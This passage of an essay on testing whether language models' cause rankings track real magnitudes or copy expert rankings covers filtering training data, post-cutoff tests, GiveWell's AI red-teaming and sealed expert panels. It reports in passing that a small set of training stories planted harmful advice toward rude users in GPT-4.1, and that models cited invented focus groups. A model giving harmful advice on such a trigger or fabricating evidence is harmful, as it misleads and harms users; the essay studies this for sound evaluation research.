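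Wide filters make a changed ranking harder to interpret, because the Copenhagen papers and GiveWell's reports contain evidence as well as conclusions. The researcher could train further models with the evidence removed and the rankings kept. If a model trained without the experts' rankings still matched them, but a model trained without the evidence did not, the evidence would be the better explanation for the match. However, the same sentence often contains both evidence and a ranking, and someone would have to decide which filter should remove it.

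A filter also has to catch nearly all the relevant documents. In one experiment, *Story Imprinting* trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, 100 of which showed a helpful character giving harmful advice after an insult. The model then gave harmful advice in 16 percent of test conversations with a rude user. Stories added at the end of training may have more influence than documents scattered throughout it, but the result suggests that a filter that caught 98 percent of the relevant documents could still miss enough to affect the model's behaviour.

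Training two models the size of DatedGPT, one with the ranking documents and one without, would take about 4,000 hours on an A100, or 8,000 dollars at an assumed price of 2 dollars an hour. Five of each would cost 40,000 dollars, and all ten would probably be too weak to rank causes sensibly. Roy and colleagues put the cost of training one model of GPT-4's class at millions of dollars. A cheaper method, which *Look-Ahead-Bench* attributes to Merchant and Levy, uses small models to adjust a large model's word probabilities. For cause rankings, the researcher would train one small model with the ranking documents and one without, then use the difference between their predictions to correct the large model. This works only if the small models learn roughly what the large model learned from the documents, and they may learn much less.

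### Adding documents

Adding documents to a finished model is much cheaper. The main experiment on priorities in *Story Imprinting* (September 2026) used stories in which one character defends a moral position while another asks questions. Half of these advocates put the safety of future generations first, and the other half put people alive today first. Details such as a sweatshirt or a mug linked each advocate to a university.

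The researchers made three sets of 6,000 stories that differed only in the names of the universities. In one set, the future-focused advocates were paired with elite universities such as Yale and the present-focused ones with less prestigious universities such as Wichita State. A second set reversed this, and a third assigned the universities at random. The researchers trained both GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6 on each set, with four runs per set for each model. They then gave each trained model the 24 pairs of fictional charities and measured its average probability of choosing the future-focused one. They also asked it 16 open questions about moral priorities, 100 times each, and used another model to classify the answers.

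| Training stories | GPT-4.1: future-focused choices | GPT-4.1: future-focused answers | Kimi: future-focused choices | Kimi: future-focused answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 25.2% | 13.1% | 23.3% |
| Universities at random | 69.2% | 27.5% | 63.4% | 61.3% |
| Elite advocates future-focused | 71.8% | 54.8% | 81.8% | 84.2% |
| Elite advocates present-focused | 44.8% | 21.1% | 68.5% | 61.8% |

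Swapping the universities shifted the charity choices by 27 percentage points in GPT-4.1 and 13 in Kimi. The number of people malaria kills doesn't depend on where a fictional character studied, so this part of the shift can't be magnitude tracking.

The stories had a larger effect. Even with equal numbers of stories on each side and universities assigned at random, GPT-4.1's future-focused choices rose from 16 to 69 percent. Perhaps the volume of discussion about future generations made charities that protect them seem a more normal choice. But the researchers also saw shifts after training on neutral stories in other experiments. All three sets of stories here were about the same moral debate, so it isn't clear how much of the shift came from the debate and how much from training on stories at all.

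The balanced stories barely changed GPT-4.1's answers to the open questions, which went from 25 to 27 percent future-focused. A tester who asked only those questions would have missed the large change in the charity choices. A few million words of stories can therefore be enough to change a model's stated priorities, and the size of the change depends on how the tester asks about them. The experiment doesn't show that models got their original priorities from documents in the same way. There is also no correct score for a choice between present and future people, since it depends on values as well as facts.

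To test rankings more directly, a researcher could train two copies of a model further on different documents. One set would report the true 2012 Copenhagen ranking, and the other an invented ranking with tobacco taxes first and child nutrition near the bottom. Neither set would include any figures on deaths or costs. If each copy's priorities moved towards the ranking in its documents, the model would be adopting conclusions without the evidence for them. The panel's reputation might make little difference, since *Story Imprinting* cites work by Slocum and colleagues in which the credibility of the people behind a claim hardly affected whether models came to believe it. But this would show only that added documents can change a model's priorities. The researcher would still have to train a model without the real rankings to find out whether they had shaped the original.

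## What do judgments published after the training cutoff add?

A model can't have learned an expert judgment that was first made public after its training cutoff. Because experts keep revising their priority lists, a tester can wait for new judgments and score the model only on those. Waiting costs much less than training a model without the old judgments.

Testers usually compare this score with the same model's score on earlier judgments. Suppose a model is shown pairs of causes and agrees with the experts on 80 percent of them when the ranking came out before its cutoff, but on 60 percent when it came out afterwards. The 60 percent figure estimates how well the model does without having read the answers. The 20-point difference is meant to show how much reading them helped, but it is harder to interpret because the earlier and later judgments may differ in other ways.

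Nobody appears to have run this comparison on cause rankings. Researchers have run it on forecasts, scientific findings and technical questions, with conflicting results.

### Scores before and after the cutoff

The clearest drop in accuracy after the training cutoff comes from forecasting. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) asked 15 models for the probability that each of 254 statements was true. The statements came from Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, and their outcomes became known between June 2024 and March 2026. In the main set of 208 statements, eleven models had cutoffs late enough for some of the outcomes to be in their training data. All eleven were right more often about statements whose outcomes were known before their cutoff than about later ones. The difference ranged from 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Mini to 26 for GPT-5.2 and Claude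 Sonnet 4.6.

Douven also ranked the 15 models by accuracy on the main set and again on 94 "clean" statements, whose outcomes became known after every model's training cutoff. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.532. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second to ninth, while LLaMA 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, rose from 14th to sixth. The average forecast of five small models had 35.8 percent more error than that of ten larger commercial models on the main set, but only 8.9 percent more on the clean statements. Much of the larger models' advantage seems to have come from outcomes in their training data.

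Some of the change in the rankings is probably noise. Douven considers 94 statements too few to rank individual models reliably and recommends at least 200 to 300. Two random samples of 94 would have produced somewhat different rankings even without contamination.

A model can also do worse after its cutoff because its information is out of date. A model with a cutoff of January 2025 that forecasts an event that December lacks eleven months of news as well as the outcome. When Douven compared the models with people, he allowed for this by using the betting price on Manifold at each model's cutoff. The models' errors were still 1.6 to 2.6 times as large as the crowd's. The same problem would affect cause rankings. A model could weigh the evidence from 2024 perfectly and still produce a different ranking from the experts' in 2026 because a large donor withdrew in between. To separate the two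 effects, the tester can give the model a briefing on what has changed since its cutoff, without the experts' conclusions.

Later questions may also be harder. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents, programs that use a language model to plan and run experiments. The researchers gave each agent the research question from a published paper, but not its method or findings, and scored from 0 to 100 how well the agent's conclusions matched the paper's. To check for contamination, they sorted 30 tasks by difficulty and compared papers published before and after the cutoffs of two models.

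| Model | Difficulty | Score before cutoff (tasks) | Score after cutoff (tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) |
| o4-mini | Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) |
| o4-mini | Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) |
| GPT-5 | Easy | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| GPT-5 | Hard | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

The later score is lower in three of the six rows and higher in the other three, so earlier papers had no consistent advantage. Without sorting by difficulty, GPT-5's average score falls by about 15 points after the cutoff, partly because six of its 18 earlier tasks were easy, compared with one of its 12 later ones. With the same mix of difficulties before and after the cutoff, the fall would be about 7 points.

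Each score in the table is an average over one to eight tasks, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect. Wang and colleagues conclude only that they found no strong sign of contamination. They also note that an agent trained on the paper would still have to write and run code to reach its findings. Ranking ten causes takes no such work, so memory could help a model much more there.

The wording of the questions can determine whether accuracy drops after the cutoff. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 difficult questions based on mathematics and physics papers, then put them to eight models. Accuracy was on average 2.2 percentage points higher on papers from after the cutoff. But when the researchers asked three of the models to fill in words blanked out of 400 of the papers' abstracts, all three did worse on papers from after their cutoffs,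 by 0.7 to 2.3 points. Three other models did 3.5 to 5.3 points worse on similar questions from an earlier collection of mathematics papers.

Earlier researchers had found a clear drop on a set of programming problems, but it also disappeared after a language model reworded the problems without changing their solutions. On questions about news events, rewording reduced GPT-4o-mini's drop from 7.6 points to 5.0 and turned GPT-4's drop of 1.0 into a gain of 2.8.

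To find out why, Zhang and colleagues used OLMo2, a model with public training data, and 40 papers from those data. For each question, they estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's handling of it. The source paper ranked as the most influential for 77.5 percent of the fill-in questions but only 17.5 percent of the questions written by a language model. The model had been trained on the papers in both cases, so the absence of a drop doesn't show that the training data were free of contamination.

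The result may still show that contamination didn't help much. The written questions needed more than five steps of reasoning, so having read the paper may have been little use. This would be less reassuring for cause rankings, because the panel's list directly answers both a fill-in question like "What did the panel rank third?" and a reworded one like "Where would an extra dollar do the most good?"

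Whether a model's score drops after the cutoff is therefore weak evidence of whether it copies. The later score on its own is more useful than the comparison, because the model can't have read those particular answers, though it may have read very similar ones.

### New lists repeat old ones

The Copenhagen Consensus built its 2023 list on its work from 2014 and 2015, which identified 16 areas containing policies with a benefit-cost ratio of at least 15. The project asked academic advisers whether the policies would probably still meet that standard, and searched newer research for additions. In 2015 it had estimated that expanding mobile phone coverage would return 17 dollars of benefits per dollar spent, but it dropped the policy because most countries had much better coverage by 2023. The twelve policies on the new list covered areas including nutrition, malaria, childhood immunisation,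 agricultural research and chronic disease. The 2012 panel had already chosen to fund proposals in all five of these areas.

A model trained before 2023 could therefore have predicted much of the new list by repeating the old ones. The tester can measure how well this would work with a persistence baseline, the score for repeating the experts' previous ranking unchanged.

Suppose the experts rank ten problems and later move the third to ninth place. The problems that were fourth to ninth each move up one place, and the rest stay where they were. The squared differences are 36 for the problem that fell and 1 for each of the six that rose, which add up to 42. The score for copying the old list is

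ρ = 1 − (6 × 42) / (10 × 99) = 1 − 252/990 ≈ 0.75

So a model could completely miss the experts' only change of mind and still score 0.75. A second model that assessed all ten problems for itself and reached a correlation of 0.70 would look worse.

Overlap between new and old lists weakens the case for using unseen lists. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, a model that copied documents had a 0.2 chance of agreeing closely with an unseen list, and a pass raised the probability that the model tracks magnitude from 0.5 to 0.75. If the new list mostly repeats the old one, the copying model's chance of passing might be 0.9. Even if the chance for a model that tracks magnitude rises to 0.8, the probability of tracking after a pass is 0.40 / 0.85, or 0.47, so the test is almost as uninformative as one on a list the model has read.

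The tester can subtract the baseline and report what share of the remaining distance the model covers:

improvement over copying = (model's score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

In the example, a model that scores 0.85 covers 0.10 of the remaining 0.25, or 40 percent. A negative result means the model would have scored higher by repeating the old list.

A test can also look separately at the pairs whose order changed. Ten problems make 45 pairs, and the experts' revision reverses only six of them, those between the problem that fell and each one that overtook it. A model that copied the old list would get all six wrong and the other 39 right. But the six pairs are closer to one observation than to six, because they all involve the same problem, and a model that happened to rank it last for a bad reason would get every one right.

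If the tester scored only the pairs whose order had reversed, a model that always contradicted the old list would get full marks. The tester should therefore also include problems that stayed in place, without telling the model which ones moved.

New entries avoid part of this difficulty because a model cannot copy their rank from the old list. Changes and additions are therefore the most informative parts of a new ranking, provided they reflect a new judgment about the problems. Rankings can also change because different people made them or because those people were asked a different question, as the Copenhagen rounds of 2004 and 2008 illustrate.

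### Recent changes at 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours published a major revision of its list on 26 June 2025. Douven gives approximate training cutoffs of September 2024 for GPT-5.4, January 2025 for Gemini Pro and August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6, so the revision would count as a post-cutoff judgment for the first two models but not for the third.

Few of the revision's changes would make good test items. 80,000 Hours removed three problems (building effective altruism, improving institutional decision-making and research into global priorities) to make the list clearer, but said it still considered them very important. It also stopped listing nuclear weapons separately and made them part of great power conflict. A model that kept nuclear weapons as a separate problem would lose marks because 80,000 Hours had reorganised its list.

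80,000 Hours added AI-enabled power grabs, in which a small group uses AI to seize control, near the top of its list. This is the best candidate for a new judgment, but it was partly predictable. The old list already included a similar problem, the risk of stable totalitarianism, as an "emerging challenge", and 80,000 Hours had ranked AI first since 2016. A model that had learned only that 80,000 Hours worries about AI would probably place any new AI problem near the top.

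It would be more impressive if a model could explain which of several new AI problems belonged among the main ones. In the revision, 80,000 Hours also listed the moral status of digital minds and gradual disempowerment (the possibility that people lose control to AI little by little) as emerging priorities, below the main problems. A tester could ask a model with an earlier cutoff to compare these with power grabs. A correct answer would show more than a general preference for AI problems, but the evidence would come from only a few comparisons.

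Future revisions may add less. 80,000 Hours no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to advanced AI, so the lower part of its list may stay the same because nobody is reconsidering it. The list has eight main problems, excluding emerging priorities. If 80,000 Hours reversed the top three and left the rest in place, a model that copied the previous list would still score 0.90. A model's agreement with a 2027 list about the order of factory farming and climate change might tell us no more than agreement with a 2025 list.

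### Recent changes at GiveWell

GiveWell makes many more decisions. GiveWell's *How We're Searching for the Best Ways to Help in 2026* (2026) describes a research team of 60 people and a plan to grant at least 500 million dollars during the year. In March 2026, GiveWell invited proposals for vaccination outreach in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Nigeria and Somalia, and for programmes against iron deficiency anaemia in Africa. It later considered more than 100 proposals and announced grants to 11 additional vaccination programmes.

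These decisions could provide dozens of test items, but the tester would need the proposals that GiveWell rejected as well as the successful ones. Even then, a model that rejected every proposal would be correct about nine times out of ten, so the score would have to give equal weight to finding good proposals and rejecting poor ones. A model could also easily guess that GiveWell would choose vaccination as a general area, since incentives for vaccination were already among GiveWell's top programmes.

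GiveWell's decision about chlorine dispensers is a better test because it went against GiveWell's earlier view. Before 2020, GiveWell thought that improving water quality reduced deaths too little to compete for its funding. New evidence then led it to raise its estimate of the reduction in young children's mortality from around 3 percent to 14 percent. According to GiveWell's *Safe Water Projects*, it has provided more than 125 million dollars for water quality since 2017, most of it after a major reassessment in 2022. Much of the money went to Dispensers for Safe Water, a programme run by the nonprofit Evidence Action that installs chlorine tanks beside rural water points, where people add a dose to the water they collect.

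Doubts about how many people used the dispensers first arose in Kenya. In early 2025, Evidence Action estimated from a follow-up survey that about 40 percent fewer people used them there than it had believed. According to its *Lookback*, GiveWell provisionally lowered its figures for Malawi and Uganda by 25 percent, although it had no direct evidence from either country. It also made a grant for independent surveys in both. At the time of that grant, GiveWell still called Evidence Action's chlorination work one of the most impactful health programmes that donors could support.

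The surveys found that only about a third as many people used the dispensers as GiveWell had thought, and GiveWell decided not to renew its support in the two countries. Evidence Action is ending the programme in Malawi and reducing it to 55 percent of its size in Uganda. In *Following the evidence even when it's hard*, Evidence Action says that the part of the Ugandan programme it will keep reaches about 1.8 million people, but that it expects only about 470,000 of them to use the dispensers.

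GiveWell funded the surveys in March 2025, so a model whose training data end before then can't have read the results. If it repeated GiveWell's published view, it would recommend the dispensers. The tester could give it the survey results and ask what GiveWell should do. If a programme costs the same but reaches a third as many people, it does about a third as much good per dollar. A programme that GiveWell had valued at 12 times its benchmark (an invented figure) would fall to 4, below the current bar of 6. A model that still recommended the programme would be relying on the old conclusion instead of the new evidence.

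In a harder version, the model would not see the survey results and would have to identify which of GiveWell's large programmes was most likely to reach fewer people than its monitoring suggested. It was reasonable to suspect the dispensers because people have to add the chlorine themselves, unlike with devices that add it automatically as water flows through a pipe. A model that gave this reason before the surveys would have shown better judgment than one that only followed the division.

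The tester has to describe the change precisely. GiveWell hasn't given up on chlorination. By January 2026 it had approved 18 grants, four of them for dispensers, for pilots in six African countries. It has also granted $5 million to the DIV Fund to look for new approaches to water quality and access. GiveWell says in *Following the data on dispensers for safe water* that the original programme still helps people. A test that recorded all this as "water chlorination fell" would penalise a model for correctly thinking that chlorination can be worth funding.

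The surveys showed that a particular programme reached fewer people, but the number of people who die from contaminated water was the same as before. GiveWell's lower funding bar also left the size of the problems unchanged. These are changes in priority, and a model could predict them well by applying GiveWell's method, even if it estimated the size of different problems poorly.

### Keeping the model from finding the answer

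A training cutoff doesn't prevent circularity if the model can search the web during the test. A chatbot asked to rank the world's problems may base its answer on the current 80,000 Hours page. Wang and colleagues worried that their agents would look up the papers whose findings they were supposed to rediscover. They inspected the agents' records and found no sign of this, but they couldn't block particular web pages for the commercial agents.

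Turning off web search solves most of the problem, if the tester can be sure that it is off. Because commercial models might look things up without showing it, Zhang and colleagues also tested open models hosted by other companies, and found the same general pattern. For a cause ranking, the tester could run an open model on a computer with no internet connection. The tester could also ask the model directly about the new judgment. If its training data supposedly end in 2025 but it can report that GiveWell lowered its bar to six in May 2026, it has somehow had access to the answer.

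The cutoff is often uncertain. Douven used approximate dates from developers' documentation where he could, and repeated his analysis with every cutoff moved a month earlier and then a month later. The average difference in accuracy stayed at about 17 percentage points. With cause rankings, it would be safer to ignore judgments from the first few months after the stated cutoff, although this would leave fewer items.

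Developers also keep training models after their first release, and may add newer information without changing the name users see. Wang and colleagues ran most of their experiments in August 2025 with the default models of two commercial agents, and warn that those defaults may change. A tester should record the exact model version and the test date, and shouldn't assume that a cutoff published at launch still applies.

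Expert judgments can also become known before they are published. *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, a post on the EA Forum, quotes 80,000 Hours as saying that it sends drafts of major research to several outside researchers and regularly surveys experts about its main positions. Private drafts don't normally enter training data, but the people who read them may discuss the same ideas in public. The 12 papers behind the 2023 Copenhagen list took about two years to complete, and other experts read the drafts. GiveWell's doubts about dispensers also became public in stages. The relevant date is when the conclusion, or a strong hint of it, could first have entered training data, which may be well before the final announcement. Language models may also have influenced even a new conclusion, since GiveWell now uses AI to check its cost-effectiveness models.

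After these exclusions, the tester may have very few items left. Random guessing would correctly predict the direction of at least eight out of ten independent changes about 5 percent of the time. If a model's true accuracy were 70 percent, the tester would need nearly 50 changes to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing it from guessing, at the usual 5 percent significance level. The 2025 revision of the 80,000 Hours list provides a few at most. GiveWell's grants could provide more, but many depend on the same judgments about vaccination or malaria and so aren't independent.

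Judgments that one model hasn't seen may also be in the next model's training data. A model trained in 2027 will probably have been trained on text about the dispenser surveys, so a tester can't use them to compare it with a model from 2025. The older model may also no longer be available. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the programming test, developers had already withdrawn two of the models from the original study.

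The best protection is to record a model's answers before the experts publish theirs. Douven notes that Schoenegger and colleagues did this in an earlier study, which collected forecasts from 12 models on 31 questions about future events. A tester could do the same with cause rankings by asking several models today which problems 80,000 Hours will move in its next revision, or which pilots GiveWell will expand. The models should also rank the causes themselves, since a model can be good at predicting an organisation's decisions without agreeing with them. The tester would save the answers with a date and score them once the experts announced their decisions. The models couldn't have seen decisions that the experts hadn't yet made, even if they could search the web or their stated cutoffs were wrong, and the results would remain valid after the developer withdrew the model. The tester would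 still have to compare each score with the persistence baseline, and might have to wait several years for enough changes.

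## What can unpublished expert judgments show?

Experts reach many conclusions they never publish. Foundations score applications they turn down, and research teams keep lists of doubts about their own estimates. A model can't have learned a judgment that has stayed private, so a tester with access to one doesn't need to know the model's exact training cutoff or wait years for the experts to change their minds in public.

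Nobody appears to have compared a model with a held-out ranking of causes. GiveWell came closest, mostly by accident, when it asked language models to find weaknesses in its research. The models raised some concerns that GiveWell's staff already held but had left out of the material they gave the models.

### GiveWell's search for its own mistakes

Red teaming means deliberately looking for ways one's own conclusions could be wrong. GiveWell's staff did this themselves in 2023 and tried it with AI from May to September 2025. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025), published in January 2026, describes the procedure. For each area of grantmaking, ChatGPT 5 Pro's Deep Research feature compiled a 15-to-20-page overview of the academic literature. Staff gave this to a model along with GiveWell's published report on the programme and internal material, such as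 grant documents and transcripts of calls with experts.

GiveWell's researchers prompted the model to think of 20 to 30 possible critiques, check whether GiveWell's report already covered each one, assess how much it could affect cost-effectiveness, and keep the best 15. The researchers then decided which of these deserved attention. They tried Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5 Pro, and found ChatGPT the most consistently useful. Each area took about 75 minutes of staff time, most of it spent reading the output.

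| Area | Critiques generated | Useful and new to staff | Useful, known to staff, but not in the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | about 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Treatment of acute malnutrition | about 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening and treatment | about 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Malaria vaccines | about 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | at least 15 | 0 | 3 |
| Insecticide-treated bed nets | about 15 | 1 | 2 |
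| Total | at least 100 | 6 | 11 |

The eleven known issues become twelve if the malaria vaccines entry, which combines two concerns, counts as two. GiveWell judged that about 85 percent of the critiques were either unlikely to affect its conclusions or based on misunderstandings, which fits the 17 useful ones in the table. By December 2025, GiveWell had the informal impression that newer models had raised the useful share from about 15 to about 30 percent, but it hadn't repeated the test systematically.

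The three known issues about seasonal malaria medicine come closest to a held-out test, because the models could hardly have memorised the conclusions of a review that people were still writing. While the models were at work, a separate team of GiveWell staff was spending several weeks on the monitoring, delivery and costs of the same programmes, which give children a three-day course of medicine. The models flagged that nobody reliably checks whether children take the doses on the second and third days, and that a wrong estimate of the number of children in an area can make coverage look too high. GiveWell says its team ended up with similar concerns about monitoring.

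Although GiveWell kept its own opinion out of the prompt, the model's training data could have included the same concerns from other sources. GiveWell's notes cite outside publications on most of the eleven issues. For example, the World Health Organization's guidelines discuss the harmful by-products of chlorine, and a 2021 study covers the heat that bed nets are exposed to in shipping containers. A Ugandan study found that only 18.3 percent of the partners of pregnant women with syphilis received treatment. The literature overview might also have mentioned some of this material.

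The staff also identified the matches after reading the model's output. Nobody had listed the known issues beforehand, so the staff had to decide whether a vague critique counted as something they had already thought of. Some of the concerns would apply to almost any health programme. For example, hiring local workers may take them away from other useful jobs, and people who feel protected may take fewer precautions. A fixed checklist of such objections might have matched several of the eleven without a language model.

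The experiment also didn't measure the rate of missed issues. Finding eleven would be more impressive if the staff knew of 15 important issues that weren't in the material than if they knew of 100. A tester could have measured this rate with the 2023 exercise, which found four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work, according to GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*. Before publication, the tester could have asked a model for critiques and counted how many of the 14 it found. The tester could also have weighted them by importance, since GiveWell estimates that correcting them added about $37 million of grants in 2024 and prevented about $20 million.

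GiveWell's most relevant finding about magnitude is that the models' numbers were unreliable. Their output included claims that a problem "could reduce cost-effectiveness by 15-25%" without any solid basis for the figure. GiveWell thinks this may be because the models couldn't work with its large spreadsheets. The models also invented evidence. One objection was that free chlorine dispensers might discourage officials from investing in piped water. GiveWell considers this plausible, but the focus groups in Kenya and Malawi cited in support of it don't exist. A model that had learned what critics usually say about aid programmes could produce a sensible objection like this one without being able to estimate whether it would reduce the programme's value by 2 percent or 40 percent.

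### Predicting results before they are public

Researchers in other fields have tested models on unpublished results, where experiments rather than a reader's impression determined the correct answers. The clearest case is *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), which tested whether a model can predict which research ideas will work. The study used 35 ideas for new ways to prompt language models, about half from human experts and half from an AI system. None had appeared on the internet. Expert researchers then carried out the ideas, spending an average of 103.4 hours on each, and compared each one with an existing method. The prediction system picked the winner in 63.6 percent of the 33 comparisons that remained after the researchers dropped ties.

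That is 21 correct out of 33. Random guessing would do at least as well about 8 percent of the time, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 47 to 78 percent. The score could therefore be due to luck, though not to memorisation of the results. A larger test would have taken much more work, because carrying out these 35 ideas took more than 3,600 hours.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) used an easier-to-obtain source of unseen answers. Economists often register a detailed plan before they run an experiment. Vivalt gave models these plans and asked them to predict the size of each effect. Vivalt used only papers whose results first became public after the models' cutoffs, so this is a post-cutoff test rather than a held-out one.

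GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the comparison, answered 862 questions about 21 papers. Half of its predictions were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect (a standard deviation measures how much an outcome varies from person to person). Its mean squared error was 0.0213, about 39 percent lower than the 0.0348 that would have come from predicting the average effect in the other papers. Always predicting no effect would have given an error of 0.0400.

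This suggests that the unreliable numbers in GiveWell's experiment don't reflect a general inability to estimate sizes. Vivalt used newer models and asked an easier question, about one outcome in one planned study, whereas GiveWell's models had to estimate how an objection would affect a calculation spread over many sheets. But predicting a programme's effect is a different task from judging the size of a problem, so a model might correctly estimate how much bed nets reduce malaria and still be wrong about how many people malaria kills.

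A ranking could conceal such errors. *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, an article in the German newspaper taz, describes a July 2026 *Nature* study in which GPT-4 simulated the participants in 70 American survey experiments. It predicted the direction of the effects well but overestimated their size by a factor of about two. Human forecasters also tend to overestimate effects. Doubling every estimate leaves the order unchanged, so Spearman's coefficient would not reveal the exaggeration. The model's predictions were also much less accurate for 15 large studies with field experiments, so success with one kind of question may not carry over to another.

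*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people at forecasting the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the actual effects at 0.89, the combined forecasts of 119 human experts at 0.87, and GPT-3.5's at only 0.07. A cause-ranking test could include a similar human comparison, because a model whose ranking correlated at 0.6 with a sealed ranking would be ahead of experts outside the panel if they typically reached 0.3, but behind them if they typically reached 0.8.

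### A sealed panel

These studies suggest how a tester could obtain held-out judgments about causes:

1. Choose problems that people have studied but seldom ranked.
2. Recruit several panels of experts that have no contact with one another.
3. Have the panels rank the problems without consulting language models.
4. Publish a cryptographic hash of each ranking, the exact question and the scoring rule.
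5. Record every model's answers, then score them once.
6. Publish the rankings and retire the problems.

Suitable problems might include snakebite, drowning and accidents on building sites. Researchers have estimated how many people these kill, so a well-informed model could roughly estimate their size, but far fewer people have argued about how they rank among the world's problems. Keeping one new panel's verdict on malaria or climate change secret would achieve little, because the model's training data includes so many others. The tester would need about 30 problems to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

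Vivalt had the models answer without web search and report whether they recalled any results. They reported recalling results for some of the papers that had failed an earlier check for published findings, but for none of the 39 that had passed. The tester could screen problems in the same way, by asking the model whether it recalls an expert ranking and dropping any problem for which it reports one.

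Several panels are necessary because one group of experts can have unusual views. The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research and publishes their ratings. It also asks them how relevant each paper is to global priorities, and their answers range from 10 to 100. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compares the experts' ratings with GPT-5 Pro's on 45 papers. On global relevance, pairs of human experts had a Spearman correlation of only 0.13, which limits how well any model could match an individual expert. GPT-5 Pro's ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with the experts' average, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because averaging removes some of the disagreement between experts.

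The experts' ratings were public, and Klotzbücher and colleagues acknowledge that the model's training data might have included parts of the papers or discussions of them. They propose using future evaluations instead. The Unjournal receives its experts' ratings before publishing them, so a tester could collect a model's ratings before publication. This would be a held-out test of opinions about which research matters, and it would cost almost nothing because The Unjournal already pays the experts.

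New panels would take more time. Three panels of five people who each spent two hours on each of 30 problems would need 900 hours, a quarter of the time it took to carry out the AI research ideas. To keep language models from influencing the judgments, the organisers could have the panels work without internet access, using reports that people had chosen and summarised. They should also ask each member what they had already discussed with a chatbot, because those conversations could still affect their judgments.

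### Committing to the answers

The hash prevents anyone from secretly changing a ranking after seeing how the models answered. A hash function converts a file of any length into a short string of characters. The widely used SHA-256 always produces 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second file with the same string. The panel can publish the string in March and the ranking in June, and anyone can check that the June file produces the March string.

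Ten problems can be ordered in only 3,628,800 ways, so a laptop could quickly hash every ranking and find the one that matches the published hash. The panel can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it. An organiser could cheat by publishing hashes of several rankings and later revealing the most convenient one, so an outside party should register exactly one hash per panel.

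The tester also needs to commit to the question and the scoring rule in advance. Vivalt's procedure generated 14,103 questions from the registered plans, but only 1,459 were in the main analysis, largely because many could not be matched to a single usable result. Those matches were reviewed without access to the forecasts, whereas GiveWell's researchers could see the model's critiques when they made comparable decisions. In a ranking test, the tester can avoid most such decisions by giving the panels and the models the same list and deciding in advance how to treat ties and missing answers.

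Testers should score each model only once, because repeated scoring can reveal the panel's ranking. Suppose a developer can submit any number of rankings of ten problems and receives Spearman's coefficient to three decimal places each time. The developer submits an arbitrary order, then swaps the first two problems and submits again. If the score changes by 0.012, the panel placed those two problems one place apart; if it changes by 0.024, they are two places apart. Whether the score rises or falls shows which problem the panel ranked higher. Repeating this for each neighbouring pair in the original order reveals the panel's full ranking after ten submissions. Testers should therefore collect answers from every model of interest before releasing any scores.

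Sending the problems to a commercial model also gives them to its developer. The ranking stays secret, but the developer could pay other experts to rank the same problems and use their answers in training. This is one reason to retire the problems after the test. The other is that publishing the results makes them available to every later model.

What happened after GiveWell's experiment shows how quickly published items lose their value as tests. In the EA Forum post *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem — they're an architecture problem*, a developer describes a system of several AI agents that redid GiveWell's AI critique of water chlorination. The system's own agents decided which critiques to keep, so their rate of 28 out of 31, about 90 percent, is not directly comparable to the 15 to 30 percent that GiveWell's researchers found useful. The system also took GiveWell's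 published AI critiques as input, and these already included one of its four "critical" findings, a parasite that resists chlorine.

A commenter asked whether GiveWell's write-up could have influenced the analysis. The developer replied that his model's training cutoff predated the write-up and that the fact-checking agents hadn't consulted GiveWell. Neither point rules out influence from material that the system received at the start. Testing whether a new system finds problems as well as GiveWell's staff do would require a new list of problems that the staff had not shared.

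### Secret rankings from a shared tradition

Even a ranking that has been kept completely secret can be predictable from public writing. If 80,000 Hours asked a private panel to rank 30 obscure problems, the panel would probably favour those that threaten humanity's future, have few people working on them and resemble problems 80,000 Hours already lists. A model familiar with 80,000 Hours could make the same choices without having seen the panel's ranking or knowing much about the problems.

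Suppose the panel's ranking and the model's ranking each have a correlation of 0.8 with what the public tradition would suggest. If they have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The score would look good and the hash would prove that nobody copied anything, but the agreement would come entirely from shared assumptions.

To estimate how much of the agreement the tradition explains, the tester can ask another group of people to predict the ranking from the names of the problems and the panel members' published work, without any figures. This is the held-out equivalent of the persistence baseline. If the group reached 0.60 and the model reached 0.62, the model would have done little better than people who knew the panel's opinions. The baseline would be slightly too demanding, because the group would inevitably know something about a few of the problems.

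Recruiting the panels from different traditions would also help. One could consist of effective altruists, another of epidemiologists, and a third of health officials from the countries where the problems do most harm. A model that agreed closely with the effective altruists and hardly at all with the others might have absorbed their outlook, but the effective altruists might also be better informed than the other panels. Agreement with all three would be harder to attribute to any one group's writings, but all three may have learned from the same international statistics.

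### When experts consult the models

Experts may also agree with a model because they have consulted it, in which case comparing their judgments with the model's partly compares the model with itself. This is closer to what industrial psychologists call criterion contamination, as when a supervisor knows employees' test scores and this influences the performance ratings used to validate the test.

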